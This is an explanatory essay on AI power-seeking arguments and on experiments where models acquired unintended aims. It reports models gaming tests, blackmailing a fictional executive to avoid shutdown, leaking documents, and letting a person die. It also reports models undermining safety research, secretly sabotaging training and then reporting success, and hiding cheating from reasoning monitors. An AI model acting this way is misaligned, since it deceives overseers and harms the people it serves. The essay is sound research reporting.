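The agents in the proof avoid shutdown because of how their world is arranged, not because they have human ambitions. The theorem does therefore counter one common criticism, that people who worry about power-seeking are just imagining machines with such ambitions.

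### Systems that don't maximise anything

Both the theorem and the off-switch calculation assume an agent that compares its options and takes the best one. Trained systems might not work like this. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung discuss the possibility that a system's behaviour will come from many competing habits, each triggered by a certain kind of situation. In some forms of training, reward strengthens the habits that led to it in those situations and weakens others, but the system needn't be trying to get the reward. The museum's agent might have learned to read the label, look up the maker and ask the curator when it was unsure, without ever multiplying q by p by V.

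They reply that such training can still produce a system that plans, because planning is useful for many tasks. Habits could also be dangerous, because training keeps habits that work, and gathering resources often works. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also think that many humans, who are far from perfect maximisers, would plausibly take control of humanity if they could do it securely.

This shows that a system of habits might seek power, but it doesn't show how likely that is. Grace (2022) presses this point in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, describing systems that could keep a room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit. They range from an ordinary thermostat to a system that upgrades the house, pays for research, influences the owner's culture and builds a mining empire, all to control the temperature. Systems in between are good at achieving something in ordinary circumstances but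 don't look for every possible way to achieve it. She calls systems that push towards goals without being true maximisers "pseudo-agents".

Grace thinks customers may prefer the systems in the middle. Employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company's interests in ways nobody foresaw. If strong maximisers tend to cause expensive surprises, people have a reason not to buy them. An AI system meant to make Walmart profitable might then forecast sales and plan new shops without considering how to manipulate everyone's brains.

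Grace also doubts that systems would inevitably turn themselves into maximisers. Some researchers argue that an agent with inconsistent preferences has a reason to make them consistent. Grace replies that an agent with circular preferences among fruits might correct one preference and end up just as inconsistent as before. She admits that such failures are probably less common than improvements, but argues that nobody has measured how strong the pressure towards consistency is, or how much goal-directedness a disaster would require.

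The market argument works only for surprises that customers notice and are harmed by. The owner of the online shop would have got rid of his sales assistant if he had known about the invented telephone orders, but he saw only a rising sales figure. Grace accepts part of this, since she expects people to build systems with more agency than is good for society because some of the harm falls on others. Her argument gives a decent reason to expect many useful systems that never try to take over, but a weaker reason to expect every developer to build only systems like these.

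### Could a goal be close enough?

Grace also questions whether a small error in an AI's goals would be catastrophic. People's values differ, and most people don't consider it a disaster when someone with slightly different values makes decisions. If an AI's values fell within the normal human range, the future might be no worse than if some other human had chosen it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, argued that human value is fragile. If designers forgot to include boredom, for example, a superintelligence might fill the future with one perfect moment, repeated forever. Grace answers that leaving out a whole value is the kind of error people make when listing values from memory, like a child who forgets the nose when drawing a face. AI systems learn from examples, and those that generate faces almost never leave out the nose.

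Grace herself identifies the main weakness in her argument, which is that training might produce a system that understands its situation and only pretends to have the values its developers want, so that they will release it. Its real values could then be almost anything. The comparison with faces has a related problem. People can see whether a picture of a face is missing the nose, but they have to infer a system's values from what it does and whatever they can learn about its inner workings, which is difficult if it recognises tests. Grace therefore has a good argument against assuming that every small error is fatal, but it applies only if the error is small.

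### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, tried to put a probability on the whole argument. He worked at Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, and considered AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. They make plans in pursuit of objectives. They also understand reasonably well what they could do with power over people. He then estimated the probability of six premises by 2070, each on the assumption that the earlier ones were true:

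1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems (65%).
2. There are strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. It is much harder to build ones that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but still look attractive to use (40%).
4. Some of the systems in use seek power in unintended ways and cause more than $1 trillion of damage altogether (65%).
5. This grows until AI systems have permanently disempowered roughly all of humanity (40%).
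6. The result is an existential catastrophe, meaning a drastic loss in the value of the futures open to humanity (95%).

Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5%. Carlsmith thought he might add a percentage point or two for power-seeking catastrophes that didn't fit all the premises. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Neither figure includes misuse, because he left out cases in which AI gives too much power to the wrong people.

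He also gave reasons for doubting the premises. He thought the second premise could fail if collections of specialised systems did most tasks without any one of them planning. The third could fail because ordinary testing should reveal many problems, unless a system hid them. He expected smaller accidents to warn people before the fourth came true. Even $1 trillion of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, would be far from the end of human control.

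Some people object that this method makes the answer too low, because people are reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so adding more premises tends to push the answer down. Someone who gave each of ten premises 90% would get about 35% after multiplying them, even if all ten were nearly certain. Carlsmith discusses this objection, which Yudkowsky calls the "multiple stage fallacy".

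People may also forget to assume that the earlier premises are true when they estimate the probability of the later ones. If AI systems had already caused $1 trillion of damage by seeking power, that would suggest that controlling them was hard and that governments had ignored the warnings. Total disempowerment would then be more likely than it seems today. Raising the probabilities of the third and fifth premises from 40% to 60% each would raise the product from 5% to nearly 12%. The conclusion could also be true even if a premise were false. For instance, scientists might build such a system out of curiosity although nobody had a strong incentive to.

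Carlsmith accepts that these biases are possible. He replies that an argument with fewer premises can hide how many things have to happen. He tried a version with only three premises, gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is a weak check, as he partly admits, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six.

Others will think his estimates are too high. Carlsmith himself worried that they might be, because his scenario seemed to him a very specific way for the future to go, and visions like that usually turn out to be wrong. Also, most of the people he discussed it with were friends and colleagues already concerned about AI. Grace's arguments suggest lower figures for particular premises. If customers mostly want pseudo-agents, 80% is too high for the second premise, and if training usually gets values nearly right, 40% may be too high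 for the third. Halving both brings his overall estimate to about 1.3%.

When Carlsmith tried low and high estimates for all the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. The 5% is therefore a very rough estimate, and he asks readers not to put much weight on it. His separate estimates for each premise are more useful, because they help show where two people disagree. Someone certain of the first premise who kept his other numbers would arrive at only about 8%, so people who agree that such systems are coming can still disagree a great deal about the danger.

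Much of that disagreement is about the third premise. Carlsmith expected it to be hard to build a system that would never seek power in unintended ways, because developers select systems that behave well on some measure without directly controlling or understanding their objectives. Grace wrote that she didn't know what kind of system training most naturally produces. Researchers can start to find out by training present-day models and examining what aims those models acquire.

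## Training experiments in which models acquired aims nobody intended

Developers can't write an aim directly into a large AI model. They choose a measurable stand-in for what they want, and an automatic procedure adjusts the model until it scores well.

Developers can teach a model to program by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. They want correct programs but can't read millions of them, so they write tests for each task and score each program 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. The model attempts each task many times. After each round, the training procedure adjusts the model's weights to make whatever it did in the attempts that passed more likely.

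A model can score 1 in several ways. It might write a correct program, write one that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected answers, or edit the test so that anything passes. Suppose the tasks are hard, and honest attempts pass 30% of the time while editing the test works 95% of the time. Editing the test is then about three times as likely to earn the reward, so if the model occasionally tries both, training strengthens that habit faster.

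*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such cases, describes scoring as a kind of compression. A score reduces many things people care about to one number, so a valid proof and a fabricated one may get the same score. More training can make the problem worse, because fooling a flawed grader often takes less work than doing the task.

Even a model that never cheats may have acquired the wrong aim. A model that has written only correct programs might be trying to produce useful software, to pass tests or to win the approval of whoever marks its work, since each aim would have earned the same score.

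The classic example of this problem, called goal misgeneralisation, comes from a video game. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to dodge enemies and reach a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still dodged the enemies but usually ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. The agent had learned a different goal even though the reward was exactly what the researchers wanted. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels helped greatly, but developers can only do this if they anticipate the ambiguity.

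### How little cheating it takes

Checking whether a language model's high score reflects real success often takes a lot of work. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses a task that makes this easy. A model must combine several numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. It receives one file containing the problem and another containing the test, and can edit both. Training rewards it when the test passes. The researchers separately check whether the arithmetic is right, which shows them when a model has cheated by passing the test with wrong arithmetic. They never use this check in training.

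They first trained eight publicly available models this way. Only two learned to cheat, and the others got better at arithmetic. The researchers then repeated the experiment, but first showed the models about 15,600 worked solutions from a stronger OpenAI model, which had sometimes cheated when it couldn't find an answer. Because the researchers kept every solution that passed the test, as developers commonly do, about 1.2% of the examples contained cheating. After reinforcement learning, one model that hadn't cheated before did so more than 96% of the time.

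The habit also spread to other programming problems. In one standard set, 3% of this model's passing solutions relied on cheating before any of this training, and 38% did afterwards. On these problems the model copied expected answers into its programs instead of disabling the test, so it had learned something more general than a single trick. But the results varied a lot between models. Llama 3.1-8B, a model of similar size from Meta, almost never cheated after the same training.

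Khalifa and colleagues point out that a loophole and enough training can lead a model to cheat, even without a hidden agenda. Cheating at arithmetic only makes a model a bad product. It would be more worrying if learning to cheat also changed how the model behaved in situations unrelated to test scores.

### Anthropic's experiment with real training tasks

MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues investigated this at Anthropic in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They started with a model that had only been trained to predict text and gave it information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, either through extra training documents or in its instructions. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks used to train Anthropic's own models, choosing ones they knew a model could cheat on.

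The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the same point in training, it also began to do much worse on all their tests of misalignment, although nobody had rewarded it for the behaviour those tests measured. When the researchers asked it simple questions about its goals, half of its responses included private reasoning about a harmful goal, which it then hid behind a friendly answer. It also cooperated with fictional people who proposed something malicious.

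In another test, the researchers asked the model, working as a programming agent, to help with safety research, including work on detecting reward hacking. In 12% of attempts, it tried to do the work in a way that would have made cheating harder to detect. This result matters more than the conversations because the model was acting against oversight, not just describing bad intentions.

Ordinary safety training on chat-like prompts made the model behave well in chat-like tests, but the model still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. A developer who tested it only in conversation would have thought the problem was solved.

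The researchers got better results with a much smaller change, adding a line to the training instructions that told the model cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated on more than 99% of the tasks, but the other forms of misalignment fell by 75–90%. Researchers call this method inoculation prompting.

A likely explanation is that the instructions change what the model learns from its own cheating. Someone who bluffs at poker doesn't become a liar, because the game permits bluffing. Similarly, permission makes cheating a way of following instructions rather than practice at disobeying them. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) supports this idea with experiments on models that learned from examples. Permission worked only when its meaning matched the unwanted behaviour, and the treated models still very occasionally gave misaligned answers.

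Anthropic's experiment is more realistic than most because the programming tasks were real. But the researchers gave the model knowledge of the cheats and chose tasks that were vulnerable to them, so their percentages don't measure how often ordinary training would produce such a model.

A similar experiment at OpenAI had a less dramatic result. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) report in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that a model trained to cheat on real programming tasks scored 0% on their main test of misalignment, which has 44 questions and counts only answers that show malice or promote illegal or unethical acts. On other tests, though, the model had become more deceptive and more likely to undermine oversight. Both companies found that cheating can spread to other kinds of misconduct, but a model that has learned to cheat won't necessarily give openly malicious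 answers.

### From faulty code to bank robbery

Earlier in 2025, Betley, Tan and colleagues found a related effect without any reinforcement learning. In *Emergent Misalignment*, they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model further on a small set of examples. The set contained 6,000 requests for programming help, each answered with code that had a security flaw the answer didn't mention. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming.

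On eight selected questions, GPT-4o trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, and some of them claimed that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The effect appeared in several models but was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a programming model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Models trained on secure code did not show it. The effect also disappeared when the training examples still contained insecure code but the user had asked for it for a computer security class. Anthropic later got a very similar result by changing its training instructions.

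Betley and colleagues trained their model to imitate bad answers, while Anthropic's model received only a score for its own attempts. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI tried both methods and found broad misalignment with each. They first trained GPT-4o on incorrect advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. One model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for ways to make money quickly. They then used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini for wrong answers. A score carries far less information than a written answer, so they suspect that training drew on something already in the model.

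To find out why fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o misbehaved, researchers broke the model's internal activity into about 2.1 million recurring patterns and looked for ones that had become stronger after the fine-tuning. One of these normally responded to speech by morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it reduced misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models.

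They propose that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from the text it first trains on, and that when it is later trained to give bad advice, a villain fits the examples better, so the model also takes on the villain's other habits. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar patterns in four freely available models. Strengthening individual patterns raised the rate of misalignment to as much as 62%. They searched a million web documents for the patterns' likely origin and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

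Researchers are still finding high rates of misaligned answers. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three models after narrow training on medicine, finance and sport. The models gave misaligned answers between 26.8% and 34.5% of the time on 168 prompts outside those subjects. These figures aren't directly comparable with Betley and colleagues' 20%, because the studies used different questions and marking.

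### Are these aims shallow?

Some of this evidence suggests such aims are less worrying than they sound. If training has only pushed a model into playing a villain, developers may be able to spot the role early and reverse the change.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and reduced its misaligned answers to 0.1% by training it on only 120 examples of secure code. Using correct health advice instead reduced them to 0.5%. The researchers could also detect the problem early, because the villain pattern became noticeably more active when just 5% of the training examples were bad. Misaligned answers appeared only when the share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

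The measurements are also uncertain. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that research of this kind often claims more than its evidence supports. Most studies use another AI model to judge which answers are misaligned. When Gupta and colleagues had the same answers judged in different ways, the measured rate of misalignment ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also fine-tuned a model on harmless but odd material. After training on unpopular tastes in art and design, 5.88% of its coherent answers counted as misaligned, and after training on toilet humour, 4.52% did. A rate of a few per cent might therefore mean only that unusual training had weakened the model's earlier safety training. That explanation is much less convincing for rates of 20% or 50%.

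Gupta and colleagues also distinguish what a model does from why it does it. Deceptive answers might come from role-play or a misunderstood instruction, so researchers need to change the suspected cause and see what happens before they can claim more. This distinction bears on whether these models have goals at all. A model that talks about enslaving humans hasn't acted to bring anything about. The model that cheated on 96% of its arithmetic problems did have a clear, narrow goal, which was to pass the test. Anthropic's model acted against oversight in only 12% of attempts, which looks more like a dangerous tendency than a settled plan.

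Gupta and colleagues think evidence about behaviour alone, though weak, is sufficient reason to monitor models and report incidents, as long as nobody describes an uncertain result as settled. Uuk and colleagues take a similar view of reward hacking. They rate the evidence "weakly plausible" because two studies agree but found low rates, and nobody had confirmed that it arises under natural conditions.

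Wang and colleagues at OpenAI fixed their misaligned model with light retraining, but they knew what was wrong with it, had a copy from before the damage and could bring out the bad behaviour with a few dozen questions. They say their success applies to this type of misalignment and doesn't show that light retraining will fix every kind.

Other attempts at correction have failed. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes two methods that penalise a model during training when the internal patterns behind its misbehaviour become active. With one method, a second pass through the training data produced the misbehaviour despite the penalty. With the other, the trait reappeared in different patterns. The paper also introduces a stricter method, which held through a second pass.

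Monitoring a model's written reasoning can fail in a similar way. Baker and colleagues (2025), as described in the survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues, found that such monitoring was good at detecting cheating. But when they also rewarded the model for reasoning that looked innocent, it could learn to keep cheating without mentioning it in its reasoning.

The shallow reading therefore fits the small fine-tuning experiments well, but it fits less well when the training that created an aim keeps rewarding it, or when the correction covers only some of the situations the model works in.

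### Ten known failures, and the unknown ones

The best evidence that developers can correct misaligned models is from August 2026. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) assigned AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to fix ten failures, including deception, power-seeking, reward hacking and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). Five agents worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods, tried them on a small model and compared scores.

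An agent had to improve the model on three to five tests at once, without seeing the test questions or copying answers from a stronger model. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. They also kept one more test secret for each failure.

The agents reduced all ten failures. They closed 26% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score for sycophancy, 41% for power-seeking, 82% for deception and 96% for reward hacking, with the other six failures falling between 26% and 96%. The improvements carried over to the secret tests and to models up to 4.7 times as large. In a separate trial, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the gap with about 2,400 training examples. The version that Anthropic released after its full safety training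 closed 72%.

This is impressive, but a 41% reduction leaves most of the model's measured power-seeking in place. Chen and colleagues also found that the agents themselves cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score. None of these attempts became a reported result, but Chen and colleagues note that the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

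Every success in the study depended on a test for the failure, so somebody had to have already noticed the problem, described it and written questions that brought it out. An agent has nothing to improve if a failure is new, or so rare that the tests miss it. Chen and colleagues also expect some harder failures to appear only after a model has worked as an agent for days, and each trial would then take far longer than the 30 minutes of training that their methods used. They didn't check whether the repairs would survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks, the kind of training in which Anthropic's model developed its bad habits.

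The "own goals" argument is mainly about aims that nobody has thought to test for, in a system that may recognise the tests it is given. The August results should make people less worried about the failures developers already know about, but they are much weaker evidence about a superintelligence with an unfamiliar aim.

### Who wanted the harm, and who could have stopped it

Nobody asked these models to undermine safety research or recommend robbing a bank. The researchers deliberately supplied flawed code or described ways to cheat, but they didn't choose what the models would learn from them. In the arithmetic experiment, nobody even requested the cheating examples, which came from another model. Someone who wanted to cause harm could use the same effect by secretly adding bad examples to a developer's training data, which would be misuse.

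Rewards for passing tests during training produced the cheating, and the wider misbehaviour probably came from characters that the models had already learned from human writing. These results are direct evidence against the idea that an AI system can only have the aims people give it. There is much weaker evidence that training produces the kind of stable, long-term goals that would make a system seek power over people.

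Researchers noticed the misbehaviour in these experiments and could stop every one of the models. They were looking for it, they could examine and retrain the models as they liked, and no outside company was harmed, unlike in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Even so, Anthropic's model passed the conversational tests after its safety training, and the researchers found the remaining problem only because they also tested the model as an agent.

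## The blackmail experiment: models that harmed their fictional employer

In June 2025 Anthropic published an experiment in which AI agents tried to blackmail an executive who was about to shut them down. The executive, his company and his emails were fictional. The experiment used 16 leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other developers. These were finished models that their developers had trained not to cause harm, unlike most of the models in the training experiments, which researchers had deliberately exposed to cheating or bad examples.

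Each model could read the company's email and send messages without anyone's approval. Its instructions gave it a goal, such as serving American interests. It learned from the emails that the company was changing direction, that an executive named Kyle Johnson would wipe it at 5 p.m. that day, and that Johnson was having an affair. In a message to Johnson that VentureBeat quotes, Claude threatened to give details of the affair to the board and several other people, then wrote, "Cancel the 5pm wipe, and this information remains confidential."

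Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed Johnson in 96% of attempts. The rate was 80% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1. In one attempt, Claude Sonnet 3.6 wrote to Johnson's wife instead of threatening him, posing as an automated security system and claiming that company policy required it to tell her. Grok 3 Beta called blackmail "risky and unethical" in its written reasoning but still recommended it.

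### Removing one pressure at a time

The models were under two pressures, the threat of replacement and a conflict between their goal and the company's new direction. Either alone was enough to produce harmful behaviour. In a separate scenario at a military contractor, all 16 models leaked confidential documents at least some of the time when their goal conflicted with the company's, even without a threat of replacement. In a version of the blackmail scenario with no goal conflict, some models still resorted to blackmail when they learned that a newer and better model with the same goal would replace them.

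The power-seeking argument doesn't explain this last result very well. The museum's cataloguing agent had a reason to disable its off switch because it couldn't finish the catalogue if it was shut down. But an agent that valued only the catalogue would step aside if a better agent were going to take over the same work. Some models wrote that they distrusted their replacement's real intentions, which would give them a reason to resist. Others wrote simply that "self-preservation is critical", as if survival mattered for its own sake.

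The researchers also told the models not to jeopardise human safety or use anyone's personal affairs as leverage, and blackmail fell from 96% to 37%. But these instructions described almost exactly the offence the model was about to commit, and a real employer couldn't list every harmful thing an agent might think of. Benjamin Wright, one of the researchers, told VentureBeat that models which break such instructions show a failure of training. He added that safeguards left out of the experiment, such as having a person or another AI system check the agent's messages, could still prevent the harm.

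The most extreme scenario put the executive in a server room during a life-threatening emergency. The model could cancel the alert that would bring help, a power the company intended for drills. Most of the models let him die, in up to 94% of attempts. VentureBeat calls this scenario "highly contrived", and critics made a similar complaint about the blackmail scenario.

### A lesson from research on apes

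In the 1960s and 1970s, several researchers believed they were teaching apes to use language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan, and people thought she had invented the phrase. Then Herb Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, recorded his own chimpanzee, Nim, and analysed every exchange. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim might also have learned only that making lots of signs brought food and tickles sooner. Funders withdrew from the field after Terrace published his results.

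In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) see similar mistakes in research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals. They say researchers rely on anecdotes, often lack hypotheses and control conditions, don't clearly define what counts as scheming, and describe models as if they had human beliefs and desires. Summerfield and his colleagues work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and they want better evidence because they take the danger seriously.

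Summerfield and colleagues discuss an anecdote in which GPT-4 supposedly tricked a worker on the website TaskRabbit into solving a puzzle meant to keep bots out. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model. Summerfield and colleagues do accept some alarming results, including that OpenAI's o3 often tried to cheat at chess, because it attempted to rewrite the board in 74% of games.

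To explain why controls matter, they imagine a model that is told to recommend one dessert but learns that another is better. Nobody would call the model a threat to humanity if it wavered between the two. A model that wavers between finishing its task and obeying an order to shut down may be doing the same thing in a more frightening setting. Researchers could check this by giving a model the same kind of conflict in a harmless scenario.

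Summerfield and colleagues criticise the blackmail experiment because, according to its supplementary materials, the scenario ruled out other ways of achieving the goal and put strong pressure on the model. The experiment therefore shows that models can produce blackmail, but not how often they would do so in a less contrived situation. This criticism seems right. The Anthropic researchers varied the pressures and instructions, so their study is much better than an anecdote, but in its main versions blackmail was still the obvious next step in the plot.

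Summerfield and colleagues also compare a model to an actor, who can play a gangster convincingly without wanting to hurt anyone off stage. The comparison is a good answer to claims about a model's hidden desires, but it is less reassuring about an agent that can send real email, because a threat sent while playing a role still reaches a real person.

The researchers who ran the experiment had already acknowledged that they had not seen this behaviour in real use. One of them, Aengus Lynch, told VentureBeat that restrictions on what today's systems may do mostly prevent such actions. But according to Uuk and colleagues, the researchers also noted that the artificial setting might lead them to underestimate how often models would do this in the real world.

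Summerfield and colleagues argue against another possible defense of the experiment, that one frightening example is enough to justify precautions. When a tennis player wrongly calls a serve out, they point out, nobody can tell from that one call whether the player was cheating or made a mistake. The 96% blackmail rate is based on many responses, but they all come from one carefully arranged scenario.

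### A story the models already knew

Later work at Anthropic supports the idea that the models were partly continuing a story. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations for the blackmail: the safety training might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour, the behaviour might have spread from training on other tasks, or the safety training might have had a gap.

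They think a gap in safety training was mostly responsible. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, nearly all of its safety training consisted of conversations, with no email account or other tools. In the blackmail scenario, Claude therefore fell back on what it had learned from ordinary text. It treated its instructions as the opening of a dramatic story and did what an AI character might do next, probably drawing on science fiction.

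In a related scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The researchers also trained a model on documents about Anthropic's written principles for Claude and on fictional stories about AIs that behaved well. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

This makes the experiment weaker evidence that models work out for themselves that they need to survive. The behaviour still isn't harmless, because nobody intended the model to have an aim copied from fiction. But it suggests that developers may be able to correct the behaviour by changing what the model learns about how an AI should act.

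Showing the model good behaviour wasn't enough to correct the problem. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an AI faced a similar temptation and didn't give in, but its average rate of misbehaviour on three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. The most efficient method used conversations in which a user faced a dilemma and Claude gave thoughtful advice. It matched the lowest rate achieved with the temptation examples, about 1%, using one twenty-eighth as much text.

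Anthropic now reports a score of 0% for Claude Opus 4.5 on its agentic misalignment tests, which include the blackmail scenario. The Jerusalem Post reports that the perfect scores began with Claude Haiku 4.5 and continued in later releases. However, Haiku 4.5 was one of two released models that Anthropic had trained on scenarios resembling the test. The other, Claude Sonnet 4.5, also had a blackmail rate near zero, but it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. A developer can therefore remove the behaviour a test measures without removing the wider problem. Kutasov and colleagues say even the result for Opus 4.5 doesn't guarantee that it would be safe in every situation.

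### New scenarios for the models of 2026

A year later, in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and other colleagues (2026) tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in new simulated workplaces. They were deliberately looking for failures and found several.

In one scenario, an AI agent works on a fictional safety project at an AI company. The team wants to train a model in a way that may remove the model's ability to report on its own internal states. The agent finds a record of its own earlier objections, which the project lead has overruled. As the agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly made the training have no effect, then reported that everything had gone well. It admitted what it had done only after the project lead asked direct questions.

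Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered without permission in 19 of 20 attempts, and in 11 of those it hid what it had done. Kimi K2.6, from Moonshot AI, interfered secretly once. The other ten models never interfered secretly in a total of 200 attempts, but many openly blocked or changed the work without permission. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, did this in 13 of 20 attempts.

These figures don't rank the models by safety, because Lynch and colleagues adjusted the scenario mainly while testing it on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Other models might have interfered in a different version. The agent's earlier objections were also scripted, so Summerfield and colleagues' comparison with an actor may still apply. But the agent had more choices than in the blackmail scenario. It could refuse or object openly, and most models that interfered told the team.

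At least one public case has also occurred outside a simulation. Lynch and colleagues mention an autonomous agent that submitted a change to matplotlib, a programming library. When a maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into accepting it.

### Why high and low scores are both hard to interpret

In one version of the 2025 experiment, the researchers asked Claude to decide whether it was in a test or in real use. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded it was in a test.

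Claude may have behaved better when it thought it was being tested. If so, the model might behave worse in real use than a low score suggests. This is the most worrying explanation, but the figures don't prove it, because the researchers didn't assign Claude's belief at random. In some attempts, more careful reasoning may have led Claude both to notice the artificial setting and to reject blackmail. Both rates are also well below the 96% for Claude Opus 4 in the main experiment, so being asked the question may have changed what Claude did.

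A high score could also be misleading. A model that recognises a scenario as fictional may play along with the plot because nobody real will suffer. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the project more often than any other model, and it also wrote most often that it might be in a test, in 12 of 20 attempts. It secretly sabotaged the project in 7 of those 12 attempts, and in 4 of the 8 in which it didn't mention a test. With such small numbers, the difference could easily be chance.

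Removing the attempts in which a model mentions a test can still leave attempts in which it responded to signs of a test without writing about them. Newer models may also have been trained on descriptions of the blackmail experiment. Kutasov and colleagues avoided this in most of their experiments by using models trained on text collected before Anthropic published the blackmail experiment.

Summerfield and colleagues doubt that "evaluation awareness" is the right name for what researchers have measured. A model can distinguish records of tests from records of real conversations, but an image classifier can also distinguish indoor scenes from outdoor ones without knowing where its own computer is. This is a fair objection to claims about self-knowledge, but if a model reacts differently to anything that looks like a test, its score can still be misleading, whether or not it knows that it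 is the one being tested.

### How strong is the evidence overall?

The blackmail experiment is one of the 19 studies that Uuk and colleagues assessed. Three of the researchers independently rated each study on accuracy of measurement, coverage and realism, and they settled disagreements by majority vote.

A study with an "insufficient" mark on any of these counted as speculative evidence. If most of its marks were "proceed with caution", it made the property weakly plausible or weakly implausible, depending on its findings. Uuk and colleagues then combined the studies of each property and checked how stricter or more generous marking might change the verdicts.

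| Property | Studies | Verdict | With stricter marking | With more generous marking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strategic deception | 7 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |
| Agency | 3 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Highly plausible |
| Self-preservation | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
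| Persuasion | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation | 1 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | 2 | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | 6 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible | Weakly plausible |

Two properties, autonomous replication and situational awareness, scored lower than the rest. The two studies of autonomous replication gave conflicting evidence. The best-designed study of situational awareness, a model's ability to understand and use facts about itself and its circumstances, found evidence against that ability. Situational awareness is also the only property for which a change in marking could reverse the verdict.

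Uuk and colleagues counted the blackmail experiment as weak evidence for agency, self-preservation and strategic deception. They found it most convincing as a test of agency, because the models carried out plans by themselves. It was less convincing as a test of self-preservation. A harmful act was the model's only way to protect its goal, so it may just have been solving the problem it faced. The three markers gave three different marks on whether the experiment measured deception, the only such split among 75 decisions.

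The overall verdict of "weakly plausible" isn't a probability, and better studies could raise or lower it. Uuk and colleagues don't calculate how likely the eight properties are to occur together, or determine whether all eight would be enough for a system to escape control.

Uuk and colleagues chose the studies partly for their influence, which probably favoured striking results over experiments that found nothing, but they still rated none of the properties above "weakly plausible". This counts against the claim that experiments have already shown AI systems can escape control. But the systems date from mid-2025 or earlier, and Uuk and colleagues stress that weak evidence about these systems doesn't refute the theoretical argument about more capable ones. Some of the evidence may never become much stronger, because a fully realistic test of a dangerous ability could itself be dangerous.

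### Whose idea was the blackmail?

No one in the experiment asked the models to blackmail anyone. The researchers created a situation that gave the models a reason to do it, but left the choice to them, and in one version explicitly forbade it. In GTG-1002's spying campaign, by contrast, people wanted the harm from the start.

The aim came partly from the researchers, who had given the models a goal to protect. The models found the harmful method themselves, much as the online shop's assistant found that it could invent telephone orders. But when a model resisted a replacement that shared its goal, its tendency to try to stay in operation didn't come from its instructions. It most likely came from its training, which included stories about machines that refuse to be switched off.

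People could have stopped the blackmail fairly easily by checking the agent's emails before they went out. Even without that check, a blackmailer has to tell the victim about the threat. The secret sabotage in the 2026 scenario would have been much harder to catch, because the training appeared to finish normally and the agent reported success.

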